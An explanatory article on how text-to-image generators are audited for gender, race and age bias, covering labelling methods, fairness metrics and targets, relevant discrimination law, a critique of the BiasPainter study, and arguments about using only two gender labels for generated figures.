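# Testing generated images for gender, race and age bias when identity cannot be seen

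## How are generated pictures of people tested for bias?

Text-to-image generators are AI systems that turn a written prompt into a picture. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, race or age, but almost any picture of a doctor will suggest all three, so the generator fills them in from patterns in its training data. If nearly every doctor looks like a white man in his forties, people who see the pictures in advertising, teaching or news get a skewed idea of who doctors are.

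Researchers and developers test image generators for bias with audits, which are systematic tests of a model's outputs. Most of these audits concern protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as sex, race or age, on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Auditors mainly count the people shown in the generated pictures, who are not real.

### The usual procedure

An auditor writes a neutral prompt, generates many images from it, labels the person in each image, and compares each group's share with a target distribution, the shares that the auditor treats as unbiased. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, followed these steps with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators. They put 20 occupations into five templates, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and made 20 images from each prompt, or 100 per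 occupation for each version and 8,000 in all. DeepFace, a face-analysis program that labelled every face as a man or a woman, labelled 76.4% of them men, and men were the majority for all four versions.

The number of images matters because generators are partly random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) sends each prompt to the model one hundred times, with fixed instructions for an ID-style portrait of exactly one person, so that crowds and odd camera angles do not interfere with the labelling.

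The wording of a prompt also affects the gender of the people generated, even between phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave four such phrases to two commercial generators, 400 times each. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99.2% of images for "a human being" but in only 27.5% for "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women in 93.7% of images across the same four prompts. The result of an audit that uses one phrase and one generator can therefore depend heavily on which ones it uses.

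Pooling the prompts can also hide bias. A generator that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman would show equal shares of men and women across the two prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for an earlier ChatGPT image generator, reports both pooled and per-prompt results. Across prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 79% of the people were male. When OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, only 46% of the prompts produced more than one gender, so the typical prompt was more one-sided than the pooled figure suggests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report tests for sexual, violent and other prohibited images, but no comparable counts.

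### Three ways of labelling

Human annotators look at each picture and choose labels from a list. For a study of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had reviewers sort 2,800 images by gender and race. Because annotators disagree, careful studies use more than one. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people independently labelled 1,200 images for gender, ethnicity and apparent age, and the researchers measured how often they agreed. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) used three annotators and took the majority vote. The annotators could also answer "Other" or "Can't answer", options that many audits do not offer.

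An attribute classifier, such as DeepFace, is a program that assigns a gender, race or age label to a picture of a person. Another common method uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The auditor uses CLIP to compare the image with the sentences "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and takes the label from the one that fits better. Both methods assign labels from a fixed list, so a person who fits none of them well still gets one.

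In visual question answering, a model takes a picture and a question about it, such as "What is the gender of the person?", and replies in words. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 47,040 prompts, labels its images this way. At eight images per prompt, a single generator produces about 376,000 images, far too many to label by hand. If the model replies "unknown", the system asks again, and it discards the image if the model keeps failing. The final shares therefore describe only the people the model could label.

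All of these methods make mistakes. Gupta and Brown checked 50 of their images by eye, for example, and disagreed with DeepFace on two.

### What the labels refer to

Everyday speech runs together several things that an audit has to keep apart.

- Sex is classification by bodily characteristics. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender. The two differ in a trans woman, whose birth certificate originally read "male".
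- Gender presentation is the visible cues of gender, such as hair, clothing and makeup. It can differ from identity: a woman with cropped hair and a man's suit is still a woman.
- Perceived gender is the gender that a viewer or a classifier assigns on seeing someone. It can vary while presentation stays the same, as when one passer-by takes a long-haired teenager for a boy and the next takes him for a girl.
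- Perceived race is the racial category that a viewer or a classifier assigns, as opposed to the one a person claims. A man who identifies as Black may look Latino to strangers.
- Skin tone is the colour of the skin, which software can estimate from the pixels. Two people can have equally light skin while viewers call one of them East Asian and the other white.
- Apparent age is the age that a viewer or a classifier assigns, as opposed to years since birth. Some people of 45 pass for 30.

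A non-binary person has a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. An androgynous person has a presentation that viewers do not readily read as male or female. Someone can be non-binary without looking androgynous, and a person who does look androgynous may well be a man or a woman.

An auditor could in principle ask about the identity, ancestry or date of birth of a real person in a photograph, but a generated figure has none of these. Naik and Nushi (2023) give this as their reason for recording only "perceived attributes" in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*. For *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers, of which 32 studied gender and six went beyond two genders. They conclude that "gender" in these papers means perceived presentation and roles, whatever word a given paper uses.

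Even skin tone, seemingly the most objective item on the list, depends on how the generator renders a face. Balestri's software measured darker skin on the women than on the men, but the women often wore blush and warm makeup, which Balestri thinks may explain part of the difference. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) measure skin tone but do not infer race from images, and they warn that a generator that meets a racial target may still miss a target for skin tone.

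### A worked example

Suppose an auditor generates 100 images of "a doctor" and the annotators label 80 of them male and 20 female. The target is equal shares. One standard way to express the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

½ × (|0.80 − 0.50| + |0.20 − 0.50|) = 0.30

In other words, 30 of the 100 doctors would have to change from male to female to reach the target. A distance of 0 means the two sets of shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. An all-male set would score only 0.50 here, because half of the target is male.

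The 100 images are a sample of what the generator could produce, so the 80% share is an estimate. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The generator's underlying rate is therefore plausibly between 72% and 88%, which puts the distance between 0.22 and 0.38. Chance alone does not explain a distance that large. With only 20 images, the margin would be about 18 points. Neither margin accounts for labelling mistakes, which do not shrink as the auditor adds images.

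Other audits use other formulas, and their scores are hard to compare. *FairGen* (2024) uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two sets of shares. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) uses normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the images spread over the categories. Luo and colleagues use cosine similarity, which treats each set of shares as an arrow and measures the angle between them, and they rescale the result so that 1 is a perfect match. Applied to the doctors, with equal shares as the target, the formulas give:

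| Measure | 50 men, 50 women | 80 men, 20 women | 100 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Rescaled cosine similarity | 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

A generator that never draws a woman still scores 0.85 on the cosine measure. Luo and colleagues report overall scores of 82 to 89 out of 100 for eight generators. Those averages also cover race and age and use other targets, but they are clearly not as good as they look.

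### Two kinds of target

So far the target has been equal shares, which *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) calls demographic parity. The main alternative is proportional representation, where the generator's shares should match those of a real population, such as the people who do the job. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) defines both precisely, using a tolerance, δ. A generator meets the equal-shares criterion if the shares of any two groups differ by no more than δ. It meets the proportional criterion if each group's share is within δ of its share in the target population.

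The same set of pictures can pass a test for equal gender shares and fail a test for matching the workforce. When Gupta and Brown asked Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for teachers, 45% of the pictures showed men and 55% showed women, which is 0.05 from equal shares and well inside the sampling margin of 9.8 points. But 74% of teachers are women according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures they used, so the pictures are 0.19 from the workforce share, about twice the margin. With δ at 0.10, they pass the first test and fail the second. The reverse can happen with surgeons. Women make up 22% of American surgeons in the same figures, so a generator that drew 80 men and 20 women would be 0.02 from the workforce share and 0.30 from equal shares.

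The appropriate target depends on what the pictures are for. If the target is the makeup of the workforce, a generator that repeats an existing exclusion counts as unbiased. Equal shares can make historical scenes absurd. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) suggests that users may want equal numbers of men and women in pictures of company chief executives, but historical accuracy in pictures of German soldiers in 1943, whom Google's Gemini had drawn as racially diverse. OpenAI states that its counts do not imply any single "correct" balance, and it separately tests for ahistorical results with prompts such as "the founding fathers".

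A real-population target also requires the auditor to choose a population. Gupta and Brown compared "cleaner" with a blended figure of 46% women, but the American statistics behind it list about 29% for janitors and 89% for maids and housekeepers. *BAFIS* (2026) compares its images with German employment statistics. Luo and colleagues use American figures for occupations and world population data for everything else. Equal shares avoid this problem but depend on the list of categories, such as half each for two genders or a seventh each for seven races. Nizam and Davis leave the choice of target to auditors but ask them to declare it in advance so that readers can dispute it. This seems the least a reader needs to interpret a claim of bias.

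Smith and colleagues add that many audits measure the distance to a target but set no limit on how much distance is acceptable. Naik and Nushi set a limit of five percentage points above or below the American workforce figures. Only eight of 43 occupations fell within that range for DALL-E 2, and seven for Stable Diffusion. A range this narrow needs a large sample. If an occupation is half female and a generator depicts women at exactly that rate, a sample of 100 images would still fall outside the range about one time in four.

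### Two directions of gender bias

A generator can show men and women in the correct shares and still treat them differently. It might draw equal numbers of male and female doctors but put the men in operating theatres and the women behind reception desks. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) therefore distinguishes context-to-gender bias from gender-to-context bias. Context-to-gender bias concerns which genders appear when the prompt does not mention gender, and the doctor and teacher counts both test for it. Gender-to-context bias concerns what else changes in the image when the prompt names a gender.

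Auditors test for gender-to-context bias by writing prompts that are identical except for one word, such as "person", "woman" or "man", and comparing the clothing, objects and backgrounds in the resulting pictures. Studies surveyed by Wu and colleagues found that several generators tended to put women in skirts and men in suits. Some of these studies also found differences in parts of the picture without people.

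Prompts that name a gender also show whether the generator follows them. Luo and colleagues, for instance, request "a male nurse" and count the pictures that match. Naik and Nushi found that 5% of DALL-E 2's images showed the opposite gender to the one requested. They also found that image quality tended to be higher when the prompt named the gender the generator already favoured for that occupation.

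An auditor can compare the clothes and surroundings in generated images without judging anyone's apparent gender if they sort the images by the gender word in the prompt. Someone still has to label the picture to check whether a "male nurse" looks male.

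## Why do tests choose gender, race and age, and why only two genders?

Auditors mostly test image generators for gender, race and age bias, though a generator's pictures of doctors could also be biased in other ways, such as in the doctors' apparent religion, class, nationality or disability. Discrimination law, earlier studies and ready-made labelling software all lead auditors to these three attributes. The earlier studies and the software also help explain why gender usually has only two values.

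### What the law protects

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names sex, race, colour, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, among other grounds.

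In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Angelina Wang (2025) describes compliance with such laws as one of the biggest motives for fairness work in machine learning. The traits these laws protect vary by country. Indian law protects caste but has no specific safeguard for age, and South African law protects people with HIV. Researchers also follow the law loosely. Wang cites a test of language models that compared people over 60 with people under 60, although American law protects workers from age discrimination starting at 40.

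Most protected characteristics don't show in a picture. Viewers usually assign a race and an age to a face, but they can rarely guess a religion or a sexual orientation. Wang observes that researchers often choose an attribute because labels for it are available, and for pictures this favours race, gender and age.

US law on sex and gender identity has changed quickly. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity. That precedent still stands, as the federal employment regulator, the EEOC, acknowledges in a statement included in Saiber's *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Workplace Harassment* (2026). But in January 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its guidance, which had listed repeated, intentional misgendering as a possible form of harassment (James, Param and Blakely, *EEOC Rescinds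 2024 Harassment Guidance Addressing Gender Identity Under Title VII*, 2026). A federal court in Texas had already struck down parts of the guidance, objecting that the EEOC had stretched sex "beyond the biological binary", as quoted by the law firm Littler.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that schools may define women's and girls' sports teams by biological sex (Bomboy, 2026). It left open whether states may instead let transgender girls play on girls' teams (Education Week, 2026). Neither Bostock nor the sports ruling concerned a non-binary person.

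The UK Supreme Court ruled in *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. The Act still protects transgender people from discrimination based on gender reassignment. A trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman.

British law does not recognise non-binary as a gender. The Court of Appeal's *Ryan Castellucci, R (on the application of) v Gender Recognition Panel* (2025) concerned an American living in London whose Californian birth certificate reads "non-binary". The Gender Recognition Panel would certify Castellucci only as male, female or "not specified". Lord Justice Singh dismissed the appeal, holding that "gender" in the domestic part of the Gender Recognition Act "is confined to two genders". PinkNews' *American loses appeal to have their non-binary identity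 legally recognised* (2025) quotes this passage. The UK Supreme Court (2025) refused permission for a further appeal in July 2025.

EU law has treated discrimination over gender reassignment as sex discrimination since a 1996 European Court of Justice ruling, but member states decide for themselves whether to recognise non-binary people, and few do. In evidence for the Castellucci case, first decided in January 2024, the British government counted four of the Council of Europe's 46 members that recognised non-binary genders to some extent. These were Iceland and the EU members Denmark, Malta and Spain.

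These laws explain why auditors test for sex, but they don't determine how many gender labels annotators need. Courts and registrars classify people by bodies and documents, whereas an annotator looking at a generated image of a doctor records perceived gender. Viewers can be unsure about that even where the law recognizes only two sexes.

### Earlier studies and ready-made labels

Only six of the 32 papers on gender in the 2024 survey by Wan and colleagues went beyond two genders. The field was also narrow in topic, with 23 of the papers looking at occupations. The survey has headings for gender, skin tone and culture but none for age, which suggests that age was the least established of the usual three attributes.

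Two years later, Gupta and Brown still used two genders. They tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion are fairer and found mixed results. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. They also calculated how far each occupation was from an even split. The average distance was 29.1 percentage points for 3 Medium, the newest version, and 28.9 for 1.5, the oldest, so the newest did no better on this measure. Even for ten historically female occupations, such as librarian and hair stylist, men made up 57.6% of the pictures across all four versions.

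Gupta and Brown acknowledge that using only two gender categories is a limitation, because their classifier, DeepFace, cannot detect non-binary or androgynous presentations. Their formula, which subtracts 50 from the percentage of men, also makes sense only if everyone else is a woman.

Auditors take such choices from one another. Gupta and Brown based their choice of occupations on earlier benchmarks. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two bias formulas from studies published in 2022, both of which compare men with women. Developers have not set a different standard. OpenAI's 2026 system cards for its image generators contain no comparable counts.

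Ready-made software reinforces the habit. In the survey by Wan and colleagues, eight papers labelled people with CLIP and three used FairFace, a classifier that assigns one of two genders, one of seven races and an age range. An auditor who runs such a program for one attribute gets the others with almost no extra work. Gupta and Brown's study is about gender, for instance, but it also reports that 59.1% of the people looked white, and leaves a full analysis of race to later work. The programs have no label for non-binary or androgynous figures, so audits that rely on them don't count these figures.

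### BiasPainter

*New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually explicit reason for using two genders. Its audit, BiasPainter, asks a generator to edit a photograph of a person instead of creating a new image. A prompt such as "a person who is a lawyer" doesn't mention gender, race or age, so the edit should leave them unchanged. If the generator consistently turns women into men, the researchers conclude that it associates lawyers with men. Starting from photographs also avoids a problem found in an earlier study, where more than 90% of the people in generated images were white, leaving few others to examine.

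The researchers chose 54 seed photos from VGGFace2, a public dataset of real people's faces. They took three for each combination of three races (white, Black and East Asian), two genders and three age groups (young adult, middle-aged and elderly), and checked by hand that each person matched the labels. This procedure tends to leave out people whose gender or race is hard to tell.

They then wrote 228 prompts covering 62 professions, 57 objects, 70 personality traits and 39 activities. Ten annotators rated how strongly each word related to race, gender or age on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped words that averaged above 3. They paired each of the 54 photos with every prompt, so each generator produced 54 × 228 = 12,312 edited images. They tested six generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and InstructPix2Pix, a research model for editing images.

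Each edited image gets three scores:

- **Gender:** +1 if a man becomes a woman, −1 if a woman becomes a man, and 0 otherwise. The labels come from Face++, a commercial face-analysis service.
- **Age:** (age after − age before) / 25. Face++ estimates both ages, and 25 years is roughly the gap between a young and a middle-aged adult.
- **Race:** (skin brightness after − skin brightness before) / 20. Software finds the face, removes the eyes and mouth, and averages the greyscale values of the remaining pixels. A positive score means lighter skin.

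A word's score for each attribute is the average over all its images. A generator's score is the average of its word scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.

Many of the results followed familiar stereotypes. "Nurse", "secretary" and "receptionist" tended to turn men into women, while "CEO", "lawyer" and "president" turned women into men. Cooking and knitting produced women, and fighting, drinking and thinking produced men. Among the personality words, "arrogant", "rude" and "grumpy" turned women into men, while "friendly", "loyal" and, less predictably, "brave" turned men into women.

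Some changes in age and skin tone were also large. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, people came out 31 years older on average for "artist", an age score of 1.24. In InstructPix2Pix, "bartender" darkened the skin by about 44 greyscale levels, and "CEO" lightened it by 24.

The researchers also tried adding an instruction to keep the person's gender, race and age the same. For the most biased professions, this cut the average score from 0.98 to 0.40 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.79 in version 2.1.

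#### Changes that cancel out

The averaging can hide bias. Suppose that "a person who is a chef" turns 10 of the 27 men into women and 10 of the 27 women into men. The word's gender score is then:

(10 − 10) / 54 = 0

A word that changed nobody would also score 0, but here 20 of the 54 people have a different gender label. The generator's overall score doesn't correct this, because it drops the plus and minus signs only after averaging. Age scores can cancel out in the same way. A generator that drew everybody as 45 would make a 25-year-old 20 years older and a 65-year-old 20 years younger, and the two scores, +0.8 and −0.8, would add up to 0. An auditor can avoid this by reporting changes in each direction separately.

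The published scores don't quite match the published formulas. Under these formulas, a word's gender score cannot go above 0.5 even if every man becomes a woman, because only 27 of the 54 photos show men, yet several words score 1.0. Every gender score in the main table is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that the researchers averaged over nine photos, perhaps of one gender at a time. If so, opposite changes would not cancel out in those scores.

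DALL-E 2's age scores have a similar problem. Only two of the 70 personality words have an age score larger than 0.55 in either direction, yet the average for all 70 is given as 0.65, which is impossible under the stated formula. The direction of the bias for a given word is therefore more trustworthy than the exact score.

#### Three attributes, three solutions

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that race and gender are both hard to read from a face, but they treat the two differently. For race, they stop assigning categories to the edited images and measure the change in skin tone, which is only a rough substitute for race. For gender, they say that people's places on a "broad spectrum" are difficult to identify "based solely on visual cues", and they keep two labels. They record age as a number.

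The tests could have treated gender more like race, for example by measuring how much the hair, makeup or clothing changed, without deciding whether the person was a man or a woman. That would not have revealed anyone's identity either, but it would have detected a change from a masculine to an androgynous appearance. With two labels, such a change scores either 0 or 1, depending on which label Face++ picks.

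The researchers also treat gender differently from age and skin tone when a picture has several faces. If a generator returns four faces instead of one, they average the ages and the skin tones. But if Face++ labels some of the faces male and others female, they discard the picture and generate another.

#### What the accuracy check could find

Wang and colleagues report that BiasPainter is 90.8% accurate, based on five annotators who compared 100 pairs of photos, before and after editing, for each attribute. For gender, the annotators had four possible answers: both people are male, both are female, the first is male and the second female, or the reverse. An annotator who found the second person androgynous had no way to record it. The check therefore measures how often annotators limited to two labels agree with a program that uses the same two, and it cannot show whether those labels fit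 the pictures.

The sample was also easier than the full set of images. For age and skin tone, it included only pairs with scores above 1, below −1 or between −0.2 and 0.2, so the annotators never saw the borderline pairs, where mistakes are most likely.

In a separate check of Face++, ten students judged whether its labels for 54 photos were acceptable and found no gender errors. But the students saw each label before judging it, which encourages agreement. The photos may well have been the same hand-picked images as the seed photos, since both sets had three for each combination of race, gender and age.

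### The reasons given for two genders

Researchers who limit their audits to two genders usually give at least one of four reasons: non-binary identity cannot be seen, classifiers have only two gender labels, data are scarce, or the results need to be comparable with earlier work.

BiasPainter uses the argument from invisibility, which is that a picture cannot show that someone is non-binary. Because the argument is about what pictures can show, more money or better software would not answer it. One objection is that a picture may be just as unable to show that someone identifies as a man or a woman.

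The fact that gender identity can't be seen also doesn't explain every audit that tests only two genders. In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) generated one set of pictures from prompts for men and another from prompts for women, then used CLIP to measure which set was more similar to pictures of, say, an engineer. The prompts determined the gender, so they didn't judge it by eye and could have added prompts for non-binary people. They would have needed to adjust their formula, which subtracts one set's similarity from the other's. They say they do not wish to reinforce a binary view of gender and hope to include more genders in future research.

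Lyu and colleagues justify using two genders partly for simplicity and partly because none of the seven automatic labelling methods they compared, including FairFace and Face++, supports more than two. This is a good reason to use two labels when testing those methods, but a weaker one when auditing a generator, because human annotators can use any list of labels. Lyu and colleagues gave their own annotators an "Others" option, with non-binary gender as an example.

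Their bias formula leaves out the "Others" label. For each prompt, it divides the difference between the numbers of men and women by the total number of men and women. Eight men, eight women and four people labelled "Others" would score 0, the same as ten men and ten women.

Audits of real people more often cite scarce data as a reason to leave groups out. Angelina Wang cites New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools, which let auditors omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The categories "man" and "woman" leave out an estimated 1–2% of Americans. More data may be hard to get, partly because collecting information about marginalised identities can endanger people in places that persecute them.

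An auditor of an image generator can make more images when a group is rare. If the target for non-binary people is 1.5%, a generator that met it exactly would still produce none in a batch of 100 images about 22% of the time (0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). With 200 images, the chance falls to just under 5%. That sample size is manageable, but the calculation assumes that someone can recognise the non-binary people in the pictures. The argument that non-binary people are too rare to test for therefore depends on the argument that their identity cannot be seen.

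The most practical reason is to allow comparison with earlier audits. If those counted men and women, a new audit that does the same can show whether generators have improved. Wang and colleagues cite three earlier studies as precedents for using two genders in BiasPainter. But according to Wan and colleagues, one of the three did not classify people's gender directly. Its researchers trained a program to detect visible items such as trousers, and argued that appearance alone should not determine someone's gender.

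An audit that uses more than two gender labels can still be compared with audits that use only two. If annotators can choose "man", "woman" or "unclear", the auditor can report all three shares and then recalculate the result for men and women only. An auditor who offers only "man" and "woman" can't identify the unclear cases later.

### Why findings about one identity may not apply to another

If an audit finds no bias between men and women, Angelina Wang's argument gives a reason to doubt that the result holds for gender in general. Fairness papers often define a protected attribute as "race or gender", or simply as a variable, and apply the same method whichever it is. Wang objects that racism, sexism and other kinds of discrimination work differently, so a researcher who moves a method from one identity to another should explain why it still works. Wang does not claim that every identity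 needs its own method.

Wang gives the example of a benchmark that tests language models for stereotypes. Its creators took sentences such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and replaced the group with every other group, which produced "Asians should not be in the STEM fields". The usual stereotype about Asian people is closer to the opposite, so a model could reject that sentence and still be biased against them.

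Audits that count only Black and white people omit multiracial people, and audits that count only men and women omit non-binary people. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but Wang warns that counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful, because non-binary is defined by its difference from those two categories. A comparison of men with women can also entirely miss misgendering, which is a specific harm to transgender people.

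Sharing methods across groups can still be useful. Wang points out that researchers are more likely to measure what is easy to measure, so adding a label to an existing test can bring attention to a group they had ignored. Methods for studying pay gaps between men and women, for instance, may also work for disabled people.

A single score can also treat different attributes as interchangeable. BiasPainter's overall score is the average of its gender, age and race scores, so one change of gender label counts as much as a change of 25 years in age or 20 levels in skin brightness. The table shows each generator's scores, averaged over the four types of prompt. Higher scores mean more bias.

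| Generator | Gender | Age | Race (skin tone) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Midjourney | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Midjourney and DALL-E 2 have the same overall bias score. Midjourney's gender score is about three times as high, but DALL-E 2 changes people's ages more. If the researchers had divided age differences by 35 instead of 25, DALL-E 2 would have scored as clearly less biased than Midjourney for the same pictures.

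## If non-binary identity cannot be seen, can male or female identity be seen?

Luo and colleagues use two categories in BiasIG, male and female. They acknowledge that some people are non-binary, but leave them out because of the difficulty of "reliably inferring non-binary gender solely from visual features". They leave out Hispanic people on similar grounds, since members of that group vary so much in appearance that a viewer could pick them out only by stereotype. The BiasPainter researchers gave much the same reason for using two genders. Written out in full, the argument runs:

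1. An audit should use only categories that a viewer can reliably infer from a picture.
2. Nobody can reliably infer from a picture that someone is non-binary.
3. A viewer can reliably infer from a picture that someone is a man or a woman.
4. An audit should therefore use exactly two categories, man and woman.

Auditors usually state the second premise, that non-binary identity cannot be seen, but not the third, that being a man or a woman can be. The first two premises only rule out a non-binary category, so the third has to justify keeping the other two. Whether it is true depends on whether being a man or a woman in a picture refers to gender identity or to perceived gender, and the argument works only if the meaning stays the same throughout.

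### If the target is identity

A photograph can show hair, a jawline and makeup, but not a person's own sense of their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, point out that many people express their gender in the way society expects, but nobody can assume that everyone does. A woman and a non-binary person can have the same haircut and suit. If the second premise means that identity is invisible, it applies equally to men and women, and the third premise is false.

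A defender of two categories could reply that an inference can be reliable without being infallible. Most people who look like women are women, so that guess is usually right, whereas a guess that someone is non-binary is usually wrong. Suppose that 15 out of 1,000 people are non-binary, and that five of them look androgynous, as do 20 of the 985 men and women. An annotator who labels all 25 androgynous people "non-binary" is right about five of them and misses the other ten non-binary people. The annotator's guesses about the 975 people who look male or female are nearly all correct. For real people, then, the categories do differ in how reliably they can be guessed, and this is the best case for the third premise.

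Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested how reliable such guesses are. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and treated the hashtag as the person's stated gender. They kept only clear photos of a single, mostly visible face. Four commercial services then labelled each face as male or female (one used masculine or feminine). The table shows how often the label matched the hashtag.

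| Hashtag | Average of the four services | Least accurate service | Most accurate service |
|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | Clarifai, 95.1% | Microsoft, 100.0% |
| #man | 97.6% | Amazon, 95.4% | Microsoft, 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | Clarifai, 77.4% | IBM, 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | Amazon, 61.7% | Clarifai, 76.0% |

The other three hashtags were #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. The researchers put accuracy for these at 0% without needing to measure it, because none of the services had a label that could be correct.

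These figures describe products sold in 2019, so they don't give error rates for current classifiers. The hashtags are also imperfect, since a trans man may well tag his photo #man. But the results show that correct guesses depended on a link between appearance and identity that holds for most real people. The services did well on people whose looks fit a common pattern for their gender and worse on people whose looks did not.

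### The critique of automatic gender recognition

Critics of automatic gender recognition, the use of software to identify a person's gender from photographs or video, object to its assumptions about gender as well as its mistakes. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 research papers on the technology, published between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable and 60.3% treated it as a matter of physical features. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture labelled female was "a man in a wig", and did not consider that the person might be trans.

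Keyes also examined 12 studies that used such software, mostly to analyse social networks. None mentioned trans people or discussed how the software defined gender. One did compare the software's labels with words Twitter users had chosen to describe themselves, such as "mom" or "husband". The labels matched for 82% of the women and 86% of the men.

The harms Keyes describes all happen to real people. A camera at a bathroom door might alert a guard to someone it classifies as the wrong gender, and the guard might call the police. An advertising screen might switch to ads for dresses as a trans man walks past. Adding trans people to the training data could reduce the errors, but Keyes argues that the software would still assign gender from outside, when trans people's lives show that self-knowledge should come first. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender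 without their consent "a contradiction in terms", and recommends that designers avoid the technology and that researchers rely on what people say about themselves.

Male and female identity cannot be seen either. Even when software labels a woman correctly, the label is based on her appearance rather than on what she says her gender is. An auditor who omits non-binary people because identity is invisible, but still counts men and women by their faces, is applying the argument inconsistently.

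Scheuerman and colleagues likewise write that self-identity "cannot be seen". They suggest that software should label visible features, such as a beard or makeup, and leave the interpretation to others. But they see a dilemma in recognising the visible markers of underrepresented genders, because it might help to reduce bias against people of those genders but could also help someone who wanted to persecute them.

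### People who do not exist

Researchers can't follow Keyes's advice to ask when a picture shows a generated surgeon, because the surgeon doesn't exist. For the same reason, a label can't insult the surgeon or lead to a police report. Quaresmini and Zanotti observe that someone misgendered by another person can correct the mistake, and they propose that software should allow the same correction. A generated surgeon can't correct a label, but also has no identity to mislabel.

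This removes the best defence of the third premise. When a photograph shows a real person, "this is a woman" may be false even if every viewer agrees with it, and an auditor could in principle find out by asking the person. With a picture generated from "a photo of a surgeon", the auditor has only the picture and people's reactions to it. The surgeon in the picture has no identity for appearance to be good evidence of, so auditors cannot measure an equivalent of the 98% accuracy that the face-analysis services achieved for women on Instagram.

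A gender label for a generated figure is accurate if it agrees with what viewers perceive. Luo and colleagues report that their labelling model was 100% accurate for sex on 1,000 generated images. They checked it against ten annotators' judgements. Both the model and the annotators chose between male and female, and the score means that they always agreed.

Fiction is a partial exception. Sherlock Holmes is a man because Conan Doyle wrote him as one, and a prompt for "a non-binary surgeon" can likewise set the gender of the person in the picture. A picture might also contain a written clue. In the Instagram study, an agender person wore a T-shirt that read "not cis", meaning not of the gender assigned at birth. Three services labelled the person male and the fourth female. A generator could draw a similar shirt, but audits usually use neutral prompts such as "a surgeon", which don't specify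 gender.

Some auditors already describe their labels in these terms. Gupta and Brown write that DeepFace assigns "apparent gender labels" to synthetic faces. Balestri explains that "men" refers to a classifier's output, not to anyone's authentic identity. Both audits use only two labels. Describing the labels this way is more honest than claiming to have counted men and women. But if an audit measures only how people look, the invisibility of identity is no reason to leave anyone out.

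### If the target is presentation

If the labels refer to presentation, the third premise is roughly true, because viewers agree about most figures. The second premise is still true but irrelevant, because the missing category is then "androgynous", which describes a look. An annotator who can tell that one figure looks like a man can also tell that another does not clearly look like a man or a woman.

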